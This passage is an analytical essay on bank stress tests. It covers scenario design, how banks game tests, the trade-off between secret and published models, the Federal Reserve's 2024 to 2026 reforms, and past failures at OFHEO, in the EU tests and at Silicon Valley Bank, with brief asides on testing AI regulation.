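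The theory helps explain why regulators run exploratory scenarios separately from the tests that set capital. In their 2019 draft, Parlatore and Philippon say that a pass-or-fail scenario has to be plausible in a way that a learning scenario does not. They add that, for capital purposes, a harsher scenario and a higher pass mark are interchangeable. A bank might need the same starting capital to keep a 9% ratio in a mild scenario as to keep 7% in a harsh one, so disagreements about whether a scenario is too severe are partly about how much capital banks should hold.

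The model assumes that banks cannot evade the question, that they answer it as well as they can, and that they don't rearrange their portfolios in anticipation of a test. It also assumes that the regulator cares only about the banks' total losses. Parlatore and Philippon justify this by assuming that healthy banks can take over failed ones, which is less convincing if the failing bank is one of the largest.

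### Choosing a few scenarios

A regulator with many banks, or many hidden exposures, will usually want more than one scenario. Aikman, Angotti and Budnik (2024) argue in *Enhancing Financial Stability* for using several, because one cannot cover the full range of risks. But every extra scenario takes the banks and the regulator more time, so the practical problem is finding a small set that misses few of those risks.

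Abdymomunov, Duan and colleagues (2024) calculate the worst plausible scenarios for trading losses in *Designing Market Shock Scenarios*. They use past market moves to simulate many scenarios and calculate how each would affect each firm. They keep the worst 1% for every firm, group similar ones, and take the most typical scenario from each group.

Their illustration has two invented firms with opposite bets on interest rates. About 300 simulated scenarios gave three bad ones for each firm, and the six fell into two groups, one in which rates rise and one in which they fall. The results, in millions of dollars, were:

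| | Rates rise (April 2022) | Rates fall (September 2002) | Worst of all simulated scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | −1,476 | +1,592 | −1,722 |
| Firm B | +1,499 | −1,291 | −1,409 |

Two scenarios captured 86% of firm A's worst loss and 92% of firm B's. Either scenario alone would have shown one of the firms making a large profit. A regulator that looked only at the two firms' combined result would have seen a small gain in April 2022 and no reason to worry. The Federal Reserve's new pair of yearly market shocks would reveal losses at both firms if the shocks went in opposite directions, but two recessions with falling interest rates would reveal losses only at firm B.

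A set should therefore contain scenarios that do damage in different ways, which a set of famous crashes may not. According to the McCombs School of Business' *Feds Can Bank on Better Stress Tests*, researchers at the University of Texas started with 2,828 historical market scenarios from between 2008 and 2019 and picked four that complemented each other. Across 1,000 simulated portfolios, the four included the single worst historical outcome about 40% of the time, and they captured heavier losses than the scenarios used by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures markets. The most accurate version found the five worst outcomes about 95% of the time, which presumably means at least one of the five, since four scenarios cannot contain them all. These results are good for such a small set, but the researchers drew the scenarios and the worst outcomes from the same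 historical record, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method would cover a kind of crisis missing from that record.

Flood and Korenko (2013), in *Systematic Scenario Selection*, instead spread a sparse grid of scenarios evenly across the plausible region. This makes blind spots less likely whatever the bank's portfolio looks like, but it means running some scenarios that do no harm.

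### The probability model behind the limit

Breuer and colleagues' search only partly overcomes the bias towards history, although they list overcoming it as an advantage. The search can consider combinations of events that have never happened, but past data determine how far away each one lies, and so whether the search may include it.

The paper's own example shows how badly this can go when the variances come from a model of calmer times. It put a 3% fall in GDP at 5.42 standard deviations below expectation, which on a bell curve has a chance of about one in 30 million in any year. The euro-area economy shrank by more than 4% in 2009, the year the paper came out.

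Correlations can mislead in the same way. The bank that bet against housing had a worst loss of \$7.2 billion because unemployment tends to rise when house prices fall, so its housing gains would partly offset its other losses. If that link disappeared in a crisis, its worst loss at the same distance would be \$10 billion.

Even with the right model, somebody has to choose the limit, and the worst case can change abruptly with it. At a limit of 2, the worst case for the riskier franc loans was a slightly weaker franc, because the bank earned its margin in francs, and the bank still made a profit of €15,400. At a limit of 4, the worst case was a much stronger franc and a loss of €26,000. At 6, the loss was €136,000. A bank that had stopped at 2 would have concluded that the loans were safe and watched for a weaker franc, when a much stronger one was the greater danger.

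Abdymomunov and colleagues avoid assuming an elliptical distribution by simulating directly from past market moves. They acknowledge that their method assumes past exposures cover future risks, and they suggest adding scenarios based on expert judgement. Relative entropy still needs a normal distribution to measure from. A regulator that does not want to choose its scenarios with any of these models can at least use one to check scenarios written by hand, and the ECB (2025) has developed indicators that compare the scenarios in the EU-wide tests with the historical record.

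AI's record is too short to estimate variances and correlations from, and experts disagree about the odds, so most tests of AI rules have to use methods that don't need agreed probabilities. Reverse stress testing is still partly usable. The imagined reporting law, with its fourfold margin, reaches its breakpoint within two years if the computation that a dangerous model needs falls more than twofold a year. Legislators can use that result without a forecast. But the tester cannot say whether a twofold fall is one standard deviation from normal or three, or how strongly it would correlate with, say, developers moving abroad. Without those figures, the tester cannot calculate how far a scenario is from normal or set a limit on that distance.

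## Do banks game the tests, and does secrecy prevent it?

Parlatore and Philippon's model does not account for banks preparing for tests. At a bank with \$1 trillion of risk-weighted assets, each tenth of a percentage point cut from the projected fall in capital frees \$1 billion to lend or pay out to shareholders. Regulators hope banks will improve their results by taking less risk, but a bank that improves its result without reducing its risk is gaming the test.

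The 12 large American banks whose buffers are at the 2.5% floor gain nothing from a better test result, but they have room to take more risk. If the formula gives a bank 1.8%, it can add risks that raise that figure by 0.7 points before its requirement rises.

### Improving a result without reducing risk

The most lasting method is to move into assets whose risk the regulator's model understates. In an invented example, a bank with \$100 billion of risk-weighted assets holds \$10 billion of loans that would lose 6% in a severe recession, and the Federal Reserve's model also projects 6%. The bank sells them and buys loans with the same risk weight that would lose 9%, but for which the model projects 4%. Its projected losses fall by \$200 million, which lowers its required capital buffer by about 0.2 percentage points before tax, while its losses in a real severe recession would rise by \$300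 million. This can happen without anyone at the bank intending to deceive the regulator, because the new loans probably pay more interest for their extra risk and now require less capital too.

Michael Barr, the Federal Reserve governor who voted against the 2026 reforms, had already opposed them when they were proposed. *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability* (Barr, 2025) criticises a revised mortgage model in which losses no longer vary by region. Under such a model, a bank could lend heavily where house prices are most inflated and presumably get much the same projected losses as a bank that lends elsewhere.

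A bank can also window-dress, which means making its balance sheet look safer just before the test date. The Federal Reserve takes the balance sheet on one day and assumes that it stays the same for all nine quarters, because a bank could otherwise plan to pass by cutting its lending in the slump. But if the bank sells a risky position the day before and buys it back a week later, the projection leaves that position out. Trading positions are harder to disguise because the Federal Reserve measures them on a date that changes every year. The Federal Reserve accepts that publishing its models may give banks more reason to window-dress, and cites a 2020 study by Cornett and colleagues of how banks behave around the tests. It does not estimate how much capital this would cost.

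The clearest known case of gaming involves temporary hedges, contracts that pay out when other holdings lose value. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025) describes "macro hedges" that some firms began to use in the late 2010s. Many of these would pay out in a deep recession much like the one in the test. They were cheap because investors thought such a recession was extremely unlikely, and they cut some banks' projected losses by billions of dollars.

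The hedges were also short-term, so a bank would have had to keep renewing them through a long recession, when their price would have soared. Suppose three months of cover costs \$20 million in calm times and ten times as much once a recession has begun. Nine quarters of cover would then cost about \$1.6 billion instead of \$180 million. The hedge protects against a crash next month but does little against a slump that lasts two years. Barr says that supervisors eventually dealt with the practice, but he doesn't name the banks or say how many there were.

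The three methods require different knowledge, so different measures make them harder.

| Method | What the bank has to know | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| Moving into assets the model treats kindly | Roughly what loss rates the model gives | Secret models, or models that change often |
| Window dressing | The test date | A date that the bank cannot predict |
| Temporary hedges | Roughly what the scenario will look like | Varied scenarios, and supervisors who discount short-term hedges |

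Banks bought the macro hedges while the Federal Reserve still kept most details of its models secret. Model secrecy was unlikely to stop them because they needed to know only that the next scenario would probably be another deep recession, which they could work out from earlier scenarios and the published policy.

### When every bank uses the same model

A bank that games the test ends up short of capital, but if all banks rely on the same flawed model, they may all be short at once. The Federal Reserve describes how this could happen. Once banks can calculate their requirements from the published models, their own risk models are less useful to them. They may copy the official models or spend less on checking their risks independently, and their lending may drift towards whatever has low capital requirements under the official models. This is known as a model monoculture.

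Suppose ten banks each use their own model, and each model has a 10% chance of badly underrating a new kind of loan. If the errors are independent, one bank on average will make the mistake, and the chance that all ten will is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same model, that chance is 10%. Real banks learn from the same history, so their errors are never fully independent and the difference is smaller, but it could still be large.

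The test is also poorly suited to detecting the problem because, as Barr points out, the Federal Reserve does not model the contagion that would follow if several large banks got into trouble together. He argues that this is a reason to keep the other assumptions harsh. The Federal Reserve notes that a bank whose own model is worse than the official model would benefit from copying parts of the official model.

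### How predictable the results became

Glasserman and Tangirala (2015), in *Are the Federal Reserve's Stress Test Results Predictable?*, compared the published results of the 2009, 2012, 2013 and 2014 tests. Eighteen banks took part in all four. For each bank and type of loan, Glasserman and Tangirala compared the projected loss in one test with the projected loss in the next. The correlation was 0.96 between 2012 and 2013, and 0.99 between 2013 and 2014. A correlation of 1 would mean that the losses in one test perfectly predicted those in the next.

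These correlations exaggerate the point, because much of what they measure is bank size. Projected loan losses in 2014 ranged from \$0.5 billion to \$55.5 billion, and a bank with a hundred times as many loans will lose far more every year. Loss rates, which divide the loss by the amount lent, are a better measure. Their correlation across all banks and loan types rose from 0.84 to 0.90, after excluding one extreme value for Goldman Sachs. It rose for every type of loan, but its level varied widely. It went from 0.66 to 0.98 for credit cards and from 0.10 to 0.41 for second mortgages.

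Glasserman and Tangirala also report the correlation between 2013 and 2014 for projected pre-tax income as a share of assets, which is closer to what determines a bank's capital. It was 0.72, though it was that low largely because of one bank, Ally. This helps explain how researchers could find the results predictable while banks complained that their requirements jumped from year to year. A bank could be fairly sure which of its loans would do badly and still be uncertain about its buffer by half a percentage point, which is \$5 billion at a bank with \$1 trillion of risk-weighted assets.

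A second result is harder to explain away. The 2014 test had two recession scenarios, one worse than the other. Each consisted of 28 variables over nine quarters, or 252 numbers, so the two could have hurt different kinds of lending. For each of 30 banks, Glasserman and Tangirala plotted the loss rates in one scenario against those in the other. The points fell almost on a straight line, which on average explained 96% of the variation. For Bank of America the line was:

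$$\text{severe loss rate} = 0.65 + 1.25 \times \text{milder loss rate}$$

A type of loan that lost 4% in the milder scenario would therefore lose about 5.7% in the severe one, and a type that lost 10% would lose about 13.2%. The severe scenario added almost no information about which loans were risky. Glasserman and Tangirala suspect that the testing process produced this regular pattern, because real portfolios would respond less regularly to a deeper recession.

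They also checked whether investors learned anything from the 2014 results. If the results had been news, shares of banks with unexpectedly high losses should have fallen the next day. Unexpected losses were not significantly related to share returns. This is weak evidence, because the sample was 17 banks and the Federal Reserve announced its rejection of Citigroup's capital plan at the same time.

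None of this proves that banks were gaming the test. A bank's result shouldn't change much if neither its loans nor the scenario changes much. The four largest banks' projected loan losses also converged between 2009 and 2014. Monoculture could explain that, but so could the fall in projected mortgage losses from their crisis levels.

The results became this predictable while the Federal Reserve was publishing only broad descriptions of its models. A bank could look up its credit-card loss rate in last year's results and expect nearly the same rate again, without seeing the models' equations. Keeping the models secret therefore gives limited protection if the regulator publishes detailed results and runs a similar scenario every year. Glasserman and Tangirala suggest making the scenarios differ in kind, adding many more of them, or modelling how banks' troubles spread to one another. The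 first change would require almost no extra resources.

### What secrecy costs

Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, built a theoretical model in which banks game the test if the regulator publishes its model. If the regulator keeps it secret, banks that fear failing avoid some loans that would benefit society.

Suppose small-business loans would lose 10% in a real slump, and the regulator's model is equally likely to project a loss of 6% or 14%.

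- If the regulator publishes a model that projects 6%, banks make more of these loans and hold too little capital against them.
- If it publishes a model that projects 14%, banks cut back on loans that are worth making.
- If it publishes nothing, banks don't rush in, but a cautious bank worries about the 14% and lends less than it should.

The regulator can solve the last problem by making the test easier, for instance by lowering the pass mark until a 14% projection would no longer fail a sound bank. Leitner and Williams prove that some disclosure may still be best, for example if banks have a strong appetite for risk or if capital shortfalls do little harm. The second condition makes intuitive sense, because gaming would then do little harm too.

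The best disclosure is often partial. In an earlier draft, Leitner and Williams (2020) found that a simple cutoff is best under some conditions. For example, a regulator might tell banks only whether the model's loss rate for a type of loan is above or below 8%. The published version shows that more complicated rules can do better.

American practice used to be a compromise of this sort. According to Duke University's *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2020), the Federal Reserve gave only a broad description of its models until 2018. From 2019 it published some equations and key variables, and showed how the models would treat hypothetical loan portfolios. The theory can't determine whether that was the right amount of disclosure, because that depends on how much disclosure increases gaming and how much secrecy reduces lending, and regulators don't have good estimates of either.

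### The case for disclosure

The legal argument for disclosure is about due process, since a bank can lose the right to pay dividends because of a calculation it cannot inspect. American agencies normally have to publish a draft of a binding rule, invite comments and respond to them, a procedure known as notice and comment. The banks argue that the models and scenarios should go through this procedure.

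Disclosure also lets outsiders look for errors. Kupiec argues in *A regulatory stress test to-do list* that confidentiality prevents anyone from independently verifying the models' accuracy, and uses data from the 2008 crisis to show how inaccurate, opaque models could lead banks to misallocate resources. This is a good argument even for someone who wants tougher tests, since an outsider might find a risk that the model misses. The commenter who could not reproduce the 2026 scenario's GDP figures from the published description was doing this kind of check.

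The Federal Reserve adds that investors could judge banks' risks better and that banks could plan their capital with fewer surprises. If a bank's total requirement is 10% but might be 11% next year, it might hold 11.5% to be safe. If it could forecast the requirement closely, it might hold 10.5%. The bank could lend the difference or return it to shareholders, but Barr regards it as a cushion that the system would lose. The value of better planning therefore depends on whether banks hold too much capital or too little.

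### The American reform, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024 the Federal Reserve announced that it would seek public comment on its models and scenarios. The banks' trade associations sued it that month, challenging the test's role in setting capital requirements and the secrecy of parts of the process. Barr says the announcement came "in anticipation of, and in response to, this litigation".

In April 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed averaging each bank's results over two years. Barr voted against the proposal. In October the Fed proposed the larger reform and, with it, published the equations, variables and coefficients of its models and the reasons for each choice. Under the October proposal, the Fed would publish this documentation every year and take comments on its scenarios and on any material change to a model. It would have to respond to substantive comments on a model change before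 using the change.

To guard against window dressing, the proposal moved the test date from 31 December to 30 September, so that the Federal Reserve would publish each year's scenarios only after the date of the balance sheets it would test. The drawback is that the balance sheets are three months older. The new date stops banks from adjusting to a particular year's scenarios, but they can still prepare for the published models and guides, which change slowly.

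SIFMA (2026), a trade association for securities firms and banks, submitted a comment letter on the scenarios and later joined the Chamber of Commerce and others in a letter on the models.

The board adopted the freeze on buffers on 4 February 2026, together with that year's scenarios. The freeze also removed the reward for gaming the 2026 test. According to *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*, one governor acknowledged that publishing scenarios early could encourage banks to adjust their balance sheets, but said the freeze reduced that risk for that cycle.

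Barr (2026), in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, dissented from both decisions. He saw the freeze as the stagnation he had warned about, because it kept requirements at outdated levels when a new test was available. He also objected that the board had adopted model changes that made the test milder but left out others that would have kept it realistic. In March, he opposed three other changes to capital rules, partly because of their combined effect with the stress-test reforms (Barr, 2026, *Statement on Bank Capital Proposals*).

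Campbell (2026) reported in *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* that the June results showed the smallest fall in the banks' combined capital since the Federal Reserve changed the system in 2020. That fits Barr's warning but doesn't confirm it, because high interest income also kept the fall small. Soon afterwards, the large banks announced record payouts to shareholders through dividends and buybacks, according to 鲍.

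The board adopted the final rules by six votes to one on 30 September 2026. They provide for annual public comment on scenarios and material model changes, and for the two-year average. The average does not start until 2028, so that it uses only results from models that have been through public comment. Averaging also halves what a bank gains in any one year from gaming a single test, but spreads the gain over two years.

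### Barr's objections and the board's answers

Barr's most concrete objection concerns the new credit, market and operational-risk models that the Federal Reserve published in October 2025. He says that using them in the 2024 or 2025 test would have raised projected capital ratios by roughly one percentage point, or about \$115 billion of capital across the banks.

The board answered that changes to the models that project banks' revenues would largely offset this. The \$115 billion is therefore the effect of only one part of the reform, and the dispute is about whether the offset will last. Barr doubts it will, because the new revenue model uses the banking industry's own estimates of running costs and of income such as fees, and banks that want lower requirements have a reason to make those estimates optimistic. When it adopted the final rules, the board also opened a 60-day consultation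 on improving the model of non-interest income, so this part remains unsettled.

Barr also expects public comment to make the tests more lenient over time. Suppose the models contain ten errors, each worth 0.2 points of capital, and the five that are too harsh cancel out the five that are too lenient. Banks have the expertise and the motive to point out the harsh ones, and once the Federal Reserve has corrected those, the test understates losses by one point. The board hopes that academics and analysts will point out the lenient ones. The first consultation on scenarios slightly supports Barr's view, since it drew only five comments and both substantive revisions made the market shock milder.

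Barr also objects that models will change too slowly if every material change needs a public consultation, as happened with the formulaic test of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac before 2008. The Federal Reserve concedes much of this. Citing *Transparency and Model Evolution in Stress Testing* (Flannery, 2019), it says that the extra work could limit the test to simpler, more familiar approaches and delay tests of new threats. It still judged that the benefits justified the costs, without quantifying the gaming it expected. Barr objected to the missing estimate in particular, because the Federal Reserve cannot take back a model that it has published.

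Michelle Bowman, the board's vice chair for supervision, defended the final rules by saying that transparency, detail and sensitivity to risk would preserve the test's strength, 鲍 reports. She argued that the public would be more confident that banks' projected losses and requirements reflect the risks they take. The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, two of the industry's main lobby groups, welcomed the rules and said public participation would make the test more accurate.

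### Separating the test from the requirement

Barr's alternative, set out in September 2025, is to stop using the test to set capital requirements. The Federal Reserve would still test the banks every year and publish each bank's result, but it could run several scenarios and change its models whenever it needed to. It would set buffers by ordinary regulation. Most banks outside the globally important group would have a 2.5% buffer, and the big trading banks would face an additional requirement based on their trading risks. Barr argues that the legal case for publishing the models would disappear if no binding requirement depended on the results.

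Others hold similar views. Feldberg and Metrick (2019), in *Stress Tests and Policy*, recommend using tests outside a crisis mainly to learn about emerging risks, and are wary of using them to force rapid changes in individual banks' capital. Christopher Appel, a former Federal Reserve official now at the think tank Better Markets, responded to the final rules by calling the test increasingly hollow. He wants supervisors to use it to find weaknesses and challenge banks' assumptions.

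Barr acknowledges that fixed buffers would fit individual banks less well. For DB USA, the bank with the highest buffer, a standard 2.5% buffer would cut the total requirement from 16.0% to 7.0%. Barr would handle exceptional cases by using the Federal Reserve's power to set a requirement for a single bank. But that bank might well challenge the requirement in court and demand to see the calculations behind it.

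Separation would reduce the reward for gaming the test, but some of the gaming would move elsewhere. Glasserman and Tangirala note that banks can optimise against any fixed scheme, including risk weights. AI developers can do the same with a compute threshold. With a fixed buffer, a bank could still move into assets whose risk weights are too low. The test might reveal the shift, because banks would have less reason to disguise it, but the bank's capital requirement would not rise unless supervisors acted.

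## What did regulators change when the tests missed a crisis?

Barr's example of a test that changed too slowly is the one for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which received a government bailout of \$187.5 billion. A test can miss a crisis because its scenario was wrong, because its model calculated the wrong losses for that scenario, or because the firm that failed wasn't tested. Regulators have run into all three problems since 2002, and some of their fixes have lasted better than others.

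### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy home loans from American lenders and either keep them or sell them to investors with a guarantee. By mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about \$5.2 trillion of mortgages. A 1992 law gave them their own regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and required it to set part of their capital requirement with a stress test. OFHEO spent almost ten years writing the test, which took effect in 2002. That year, Fannie Mae published a paper in which three prominent economists put the two companies' risk of insolvency at "effectively zero" if they met the test's standard.

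Each company needed enough capital to survive ten years of heavy mortgage losses, whether interest rates rose or fell sharply. The law required OFHEO to base the losses on the worst regional experience on record, and OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984. House prices in the test followed their actual path in that part of the country from 1984 to 1993, including an 11% fall from peak to trough.

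Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015) report in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* that house prices nationwide fell by almost 18% in the bust that began in 2007. They do not blame OFHEO for testing a smaller fall, because national price records contained no fall that large, and a test harsh enough to rule out every failure might cost more than it saved. They do criticise the timing in the test, where prices rose by 2% over the first ten quarters before falling, because mortgages are most likely to default in their first few years.

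The model was also out of date. OFHEO had estimated it from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. Even when Frame and colleagues gave it the actual house prices and interest rates, defaults during the crisis were four to five times what it predicted. In data from before 2000, borrowers who put down less than 10% were about four times as likely to default as those who put down 40% or more, but in data from 2001 to 2008 they were sixteen times as likely.

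Frame and colleagues re-ran the test for every quarter to measure how much each fault mattered. They re-estimated the model, added variables such as credit scores and local unemployment, and replaced the test's house prices with those from the actual bust. The table shows when the capital needed for the companies' main type of mortgage would first have exceeded the legal minimum of 0.45%.

| | OFHEO's house prices | Actual house prices |
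|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's model | Third quarter of 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Updated model with extra variables | Late 2007 | By the third quarter of 2006 |

OFHEO's test gave no warning before the government took over Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in September 2008. Fixing either the model or the scenario would have given about nine months' warning, and fixing both would have given about two years'. Even that warning would have been awkward to act on, because the companies would have had to raise a lot of money or cut back their business just as the housing market turned.

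The test also covered only mortgages the companies already held. More than half of those that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run before then could not have included them. Congress's auditors had advised OFHEO in 2002 to leave out future loans, because any assumption about them would be speculative. The Federal Reserve's current test assumes banks replace old loans with similar ones, so it too would miss a decline in lending standards until the bad loans were on the books.

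OFHEO had legal and political reasons for leaving its model unchanged. The law required public consultation and a test that anyone with the data could reproduce, so OFHEO published every equation and would have had to consult again on any material change. It was also politically weak. Unlike the Federal Reserve, it depended on Congress for its annual budget, and the two companies it regulated spent \$172.4 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, OFHEO's initial 2005 budget was made conditional on replacing its director.

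The government suspended the requirement when it took the companies over. The Federal Reserve keeps the model in its later test from going stale by re-estimating it every year, although its 2026 reforms bring back public consultation on material changes.

### The American test of 2009

In early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks would survive. The government had already put money into banks that passed a check of their current health, but this had not calmed the markets. In February the Treasury and the bank regulators announced a stress test of the 19 largest banks, which held about two-thirds of US banking assets, according to a speech by then Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, reprinted by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS, 2010).

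The scenario's unemployment figures were close to the real ones. They averaged 8.9% in 2009, when the actual average was 9.3%, and 10.3% in 2010, slightly above the actual peak of 10%. The loss estimates were much too high. Third Way's *Banking Crash Tests* puts them at \$600 billion for the 19 banks. Ten banks needed \$185 billion more capital in all, though they had covered all but about \$75 billion of it by the time the results came out in May. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2010), which supervises national banks, found that at the end of 2009, halfway through the test's two years, losses at its eight firms in the test were running far below the assumed rate.

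Two features help explain why investors believed the results. Regulators published each bank's estimated losses and capital needs, though they normally keep examination results confidential. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, called this a "highly unusual step" in a speech carried by ForexLive, and Bernanke later said it had given anxious investors "credible information about prospective losses at banks" (Federal Reserve (2013)). The Treasury had also promised capital to any bank that could not raise it privately, which Frame and colleagues regard as critical to the test's success. Without that promise, naming ten weak banks might have started runs on them.

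It is hard to say how much of the recovery the test caused, because American share prices had been rising since March, two months before the results. Regulators judged the test a success and made it annual.

### Europe in 2010 and 2011

European regulators copied the practice of publishing results but had no common fund to rescue banks that failed. In July 2010 the Committee of European Banking Supervisors (CEBS), an advisory group of national regulators, released results for 91 banks. Its *Aggregate outcome of the 2010 EU wide stress test exercise* (2010) reported that seven had failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Analysts had estimated a shortfall of up to €90 billion, according to The Irish Times' *AIB and Bank of Ireland pass EU-wide stress tests*.

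The adverse scenario had the euro area's economy shrinking by 0.2% in 2010 and 0.6% in 2011, after the EU's economy had shrunk by 4.2% in 2009. Investors were worried that Greece or another government would default, but the scenario did not include a default. Banks marked down only the government bonds they held for trading. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *European Bank Stress Tests* (2011) points out that banks had far more government bonds in their banking books, where they hold assets for the long term, and the test did not stress those.

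Allied Irish Banks and Bank of Ireland both passed the EU's 2010 bank stress test. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that Allied Irish's pass depended on a plan to raise €7.4 billion by the end of the year. By late November both banks were waiting for bailouts, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Irish case casts doubt on EU bank's stress test* (2010).

The European Banking Authority, which replaced CEBS, toughened the 2011 test by assuming a deeper recession and higher borrowing costs for banks, and by adopting a stricter definition of capital. Banks also had to set money aside against government bonds in their banking books, as if the weaker governments' credit ratings had fallen by up to four notches. Eight of 90 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of only €2.5 billion. The pass rate doesn't reflect the test's effect on banks beforehand: they had raised about €50 billion in the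 first four months of 2011, some of it probably in anticipation of the test.

The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU institutions, followed several banks that had passed. The pass mark was a capital ratio of 5%.

| Bank | Projected low in the 2011 test | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Dexia (Belgium and France) | 10.4% | October 2011: three governments agree on guarantees of up to €90 billion |
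| SNS (Netherlands) | 7.0% | Early 2013: nationalised |
| Bankia (Spain) | 5.4% | May 2012: nationalised, and requests €19 billion |
| NLB and NKBM (Slovenia) | No shortfall | Late 2013: government puts in €2.4 billion |

Dexia was rescued less than three months after the results. The scenario again contained no government default, and the test did not measure whether a bank could keep borrowing from day to day. Andrea Enria, who chaired the European Banking Authority, admitted to the European Parliament that the test had failed to reassure markets, "especially due to the treatment of sovereign exposures" (City AM's *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*). The European Commission defended the test by saying that government debt markets had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). That is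 a weak defence, since investors had feared this for more than a year. The Authority gave a better defence in a later reply to the auditors, quoted by FIRSTonline. It had published each bank's holdings of government bonds, so outsiders could revalue Dexia's at market prices and see how thin its capital was.

At Bankia, the bad data came from the bank. After the test, it restated its 2011 result from a €309 million profit to a €4.3 billion loss. Banks calculated their own results, and nobody examined the quality of their loans first. Fifteen people at the European Banking Authority, ten of them on loan from national regulators, had four months to review all the banks' data. A perfect scenario would not have helped much, because a model that starts from overvalued loans understates losses in any recession.

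Regulators made two changes. They first told banks to reach a capital ratio of 9% by June 2012, with government bonds valued at market prices, and the banks' capital rose by more than €200 billion. The auditors credit this with helping to restore confidence. However, the European Central Bank's promise in July 2012 to do whatever it took to preserve the euro probably mattered at least as much. The ECB then added a review of loan quality to the 2014 stress test, before it took over as the euro area's bank supervisor. The combined exercise covered 128 banks, according to Steffen. The review cut the value of the banks' assets by about €48 billion, which suggests that the earlier tests had used inflated asset values.

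### The pandemic tests of 2020

The Federal Reserve published its 2020 stress-test scenario in February, with unemployment peaking at 10%. By April the actual rate was nearly 15%. The Federal Reserve finished the planned test but added three scenarios in which the economy recovered quickly, recovered slowly or fell into a second recession. In these scenarios, unemployment peaked at between 15.6% and 19.5%, and the 34 banks' combined capital ratio fell from 12.0% to between 9.5% and 7.7%.

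The scenario with the highest unemployment did the least damage because its recovery was quick. The Federal Reserve builds its yearly scenario on peak unemployment, so that number was a poor guide to severity in this crisis. The Federal Reserve published only combined results for the extra scenarios, stopped large banks from buying back their own shares, and capped their dividends. In December it ran a second round of tests with new scenarios, then eased the limits.

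This was the fastest correction of these episodes, since the Federal Reserve changed the scenario within months, during the crisis. No large bank failed, but that is weak evidence that the new scenarios were accurate, because they left out most of the government's emergency support for households and businesses, which kept loan losses far below the projections.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology firms, had put much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds while interest rates were close to zero. When rates rise, existing bonds lose value, roughly in proportion to their duration, a measure of how long investors wait for their money:

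$$\text{loss} \approx \text{value} \times \text{duration} \times \text{rise in rates}$$

A \$100 billion bond portfolio with a duration of six years loses about \$15 billion if interest rates rise by 2.5 percentage points, and gains about \$6 billion if they fall by one point. At the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had about \$15 billion of unrealised losses on the bonds it planned to hold to maturity, more than its \$13.7 billion of common equity tier 1 capital. Its depositors, most of whom had balances far above the deposit insurance limit, withdrew \$42 billion on 9 March 2023, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

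The Federal Reserve had not yet stress-tested Silicon Valley Bank when it failed. A 2018 law had raised the asset threshold for automatically applying the toughest rules from \$50 billion to \$250 billion, and the Federal Reserve had loosened its own rules for banks in between. In its review of the failure, the Federal Reserve found that the bank would have had its first test in 2020 under the old rules, but under the new ones it was not due for one until 2024. Quartz reported that Signature Bank, which regulators closed two days after Silicon Valley Bank failed, was also missing from the list of banks to be tested.

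An earlier test would probably not have exposed the danger, because the 2022 scenario kept short-term interest rates near zero. It described a global recession with trouble in commercial property and corporate debt (Federal Reserve (2022)). The Federal Reserve started raising rates a few weeks after publishing the scenario. CU Times' *Fed's Bank Tests Overlooked Risk of Rapid Rise in Interest Rates* (2023) reports that scenarios had almost always assumed falling rates, with exceptions in 2013 and 2015. OFHEO's test, despite its faults, had covered both rising and falling rates.

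The capital rules would have limited what even a stress test with rising rates could show. They allowed Silicon Valley Bank to exclude from its capital any unrealised losses on bonds it might sell, and it chose to do so. Counting those losses, as the old rules required, would have cut its capital ratio from 12.1% to 10.4%, still comfortably above the requirement. Neither set of rules counted the \$15 billion of losses on bonds the bank planned to keep, so a test based on either would have missed its main loss in any scenario.

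The old liquidity rules would have come closer. They require a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals, and the Federal Reserve calculated that the bank would have been about \$14 billion short in February 2023. That money would have covered only a third of the withdrawals on 9 March, though having to disclose the shortfall might have forced the bank to change course sooner.

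Supervisors also had information about the bank's problems. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate that anyone could see from the bank's regulatory filings that it was probably insolvent at market prices, and he rejects the view that the 2018 law was to blame. Notes in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* show that staff planned in January 2023 to downgrade the bank for its sensitivity to interest rates, and discussed it with the board on 14 February. This evidence supports Feldberg's (2024) testimony to Congress that stress tests are not the right tool for every risk.

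The Federal Reserve responded by including rising rates in its 2024 exploratory analysis, but not in the test that sets capital. Feldberg noted that the core scenario's structure had changed little in a decade, and interest rates fell again in the 2026 version.

### Which faults came back

Regulators have had the most success in correcting models, through the Federal Reserve's yearly re-estimates and the European checks on loan values. In Europe, banks still calculate their own losses, which is the remaining weakness. The European Court of Auditors' *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (2019) found that the European Banking Authority relied entirely on other supervisors to check those calculations.

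Regulators improved their scenarios after each crisis, but mainly by adding the crisis that had just happened, and some of the improvements did not last. The auditors agreed with critics who had called the EU's 2018 scenario milder than the 2008 crisis. They also found that weaker economies often received smaller shocks than strong ones. In the scenario, Sweden's GDP fell more than twice as much as Italy's. The scenario also assumed that the central bank would stop the gap between governments' borrowing costs from widening much, although a widening gap had contributed to Dexia's collapse. National authorities helped write the scenario, and some argued for milder shocks to their own countries.

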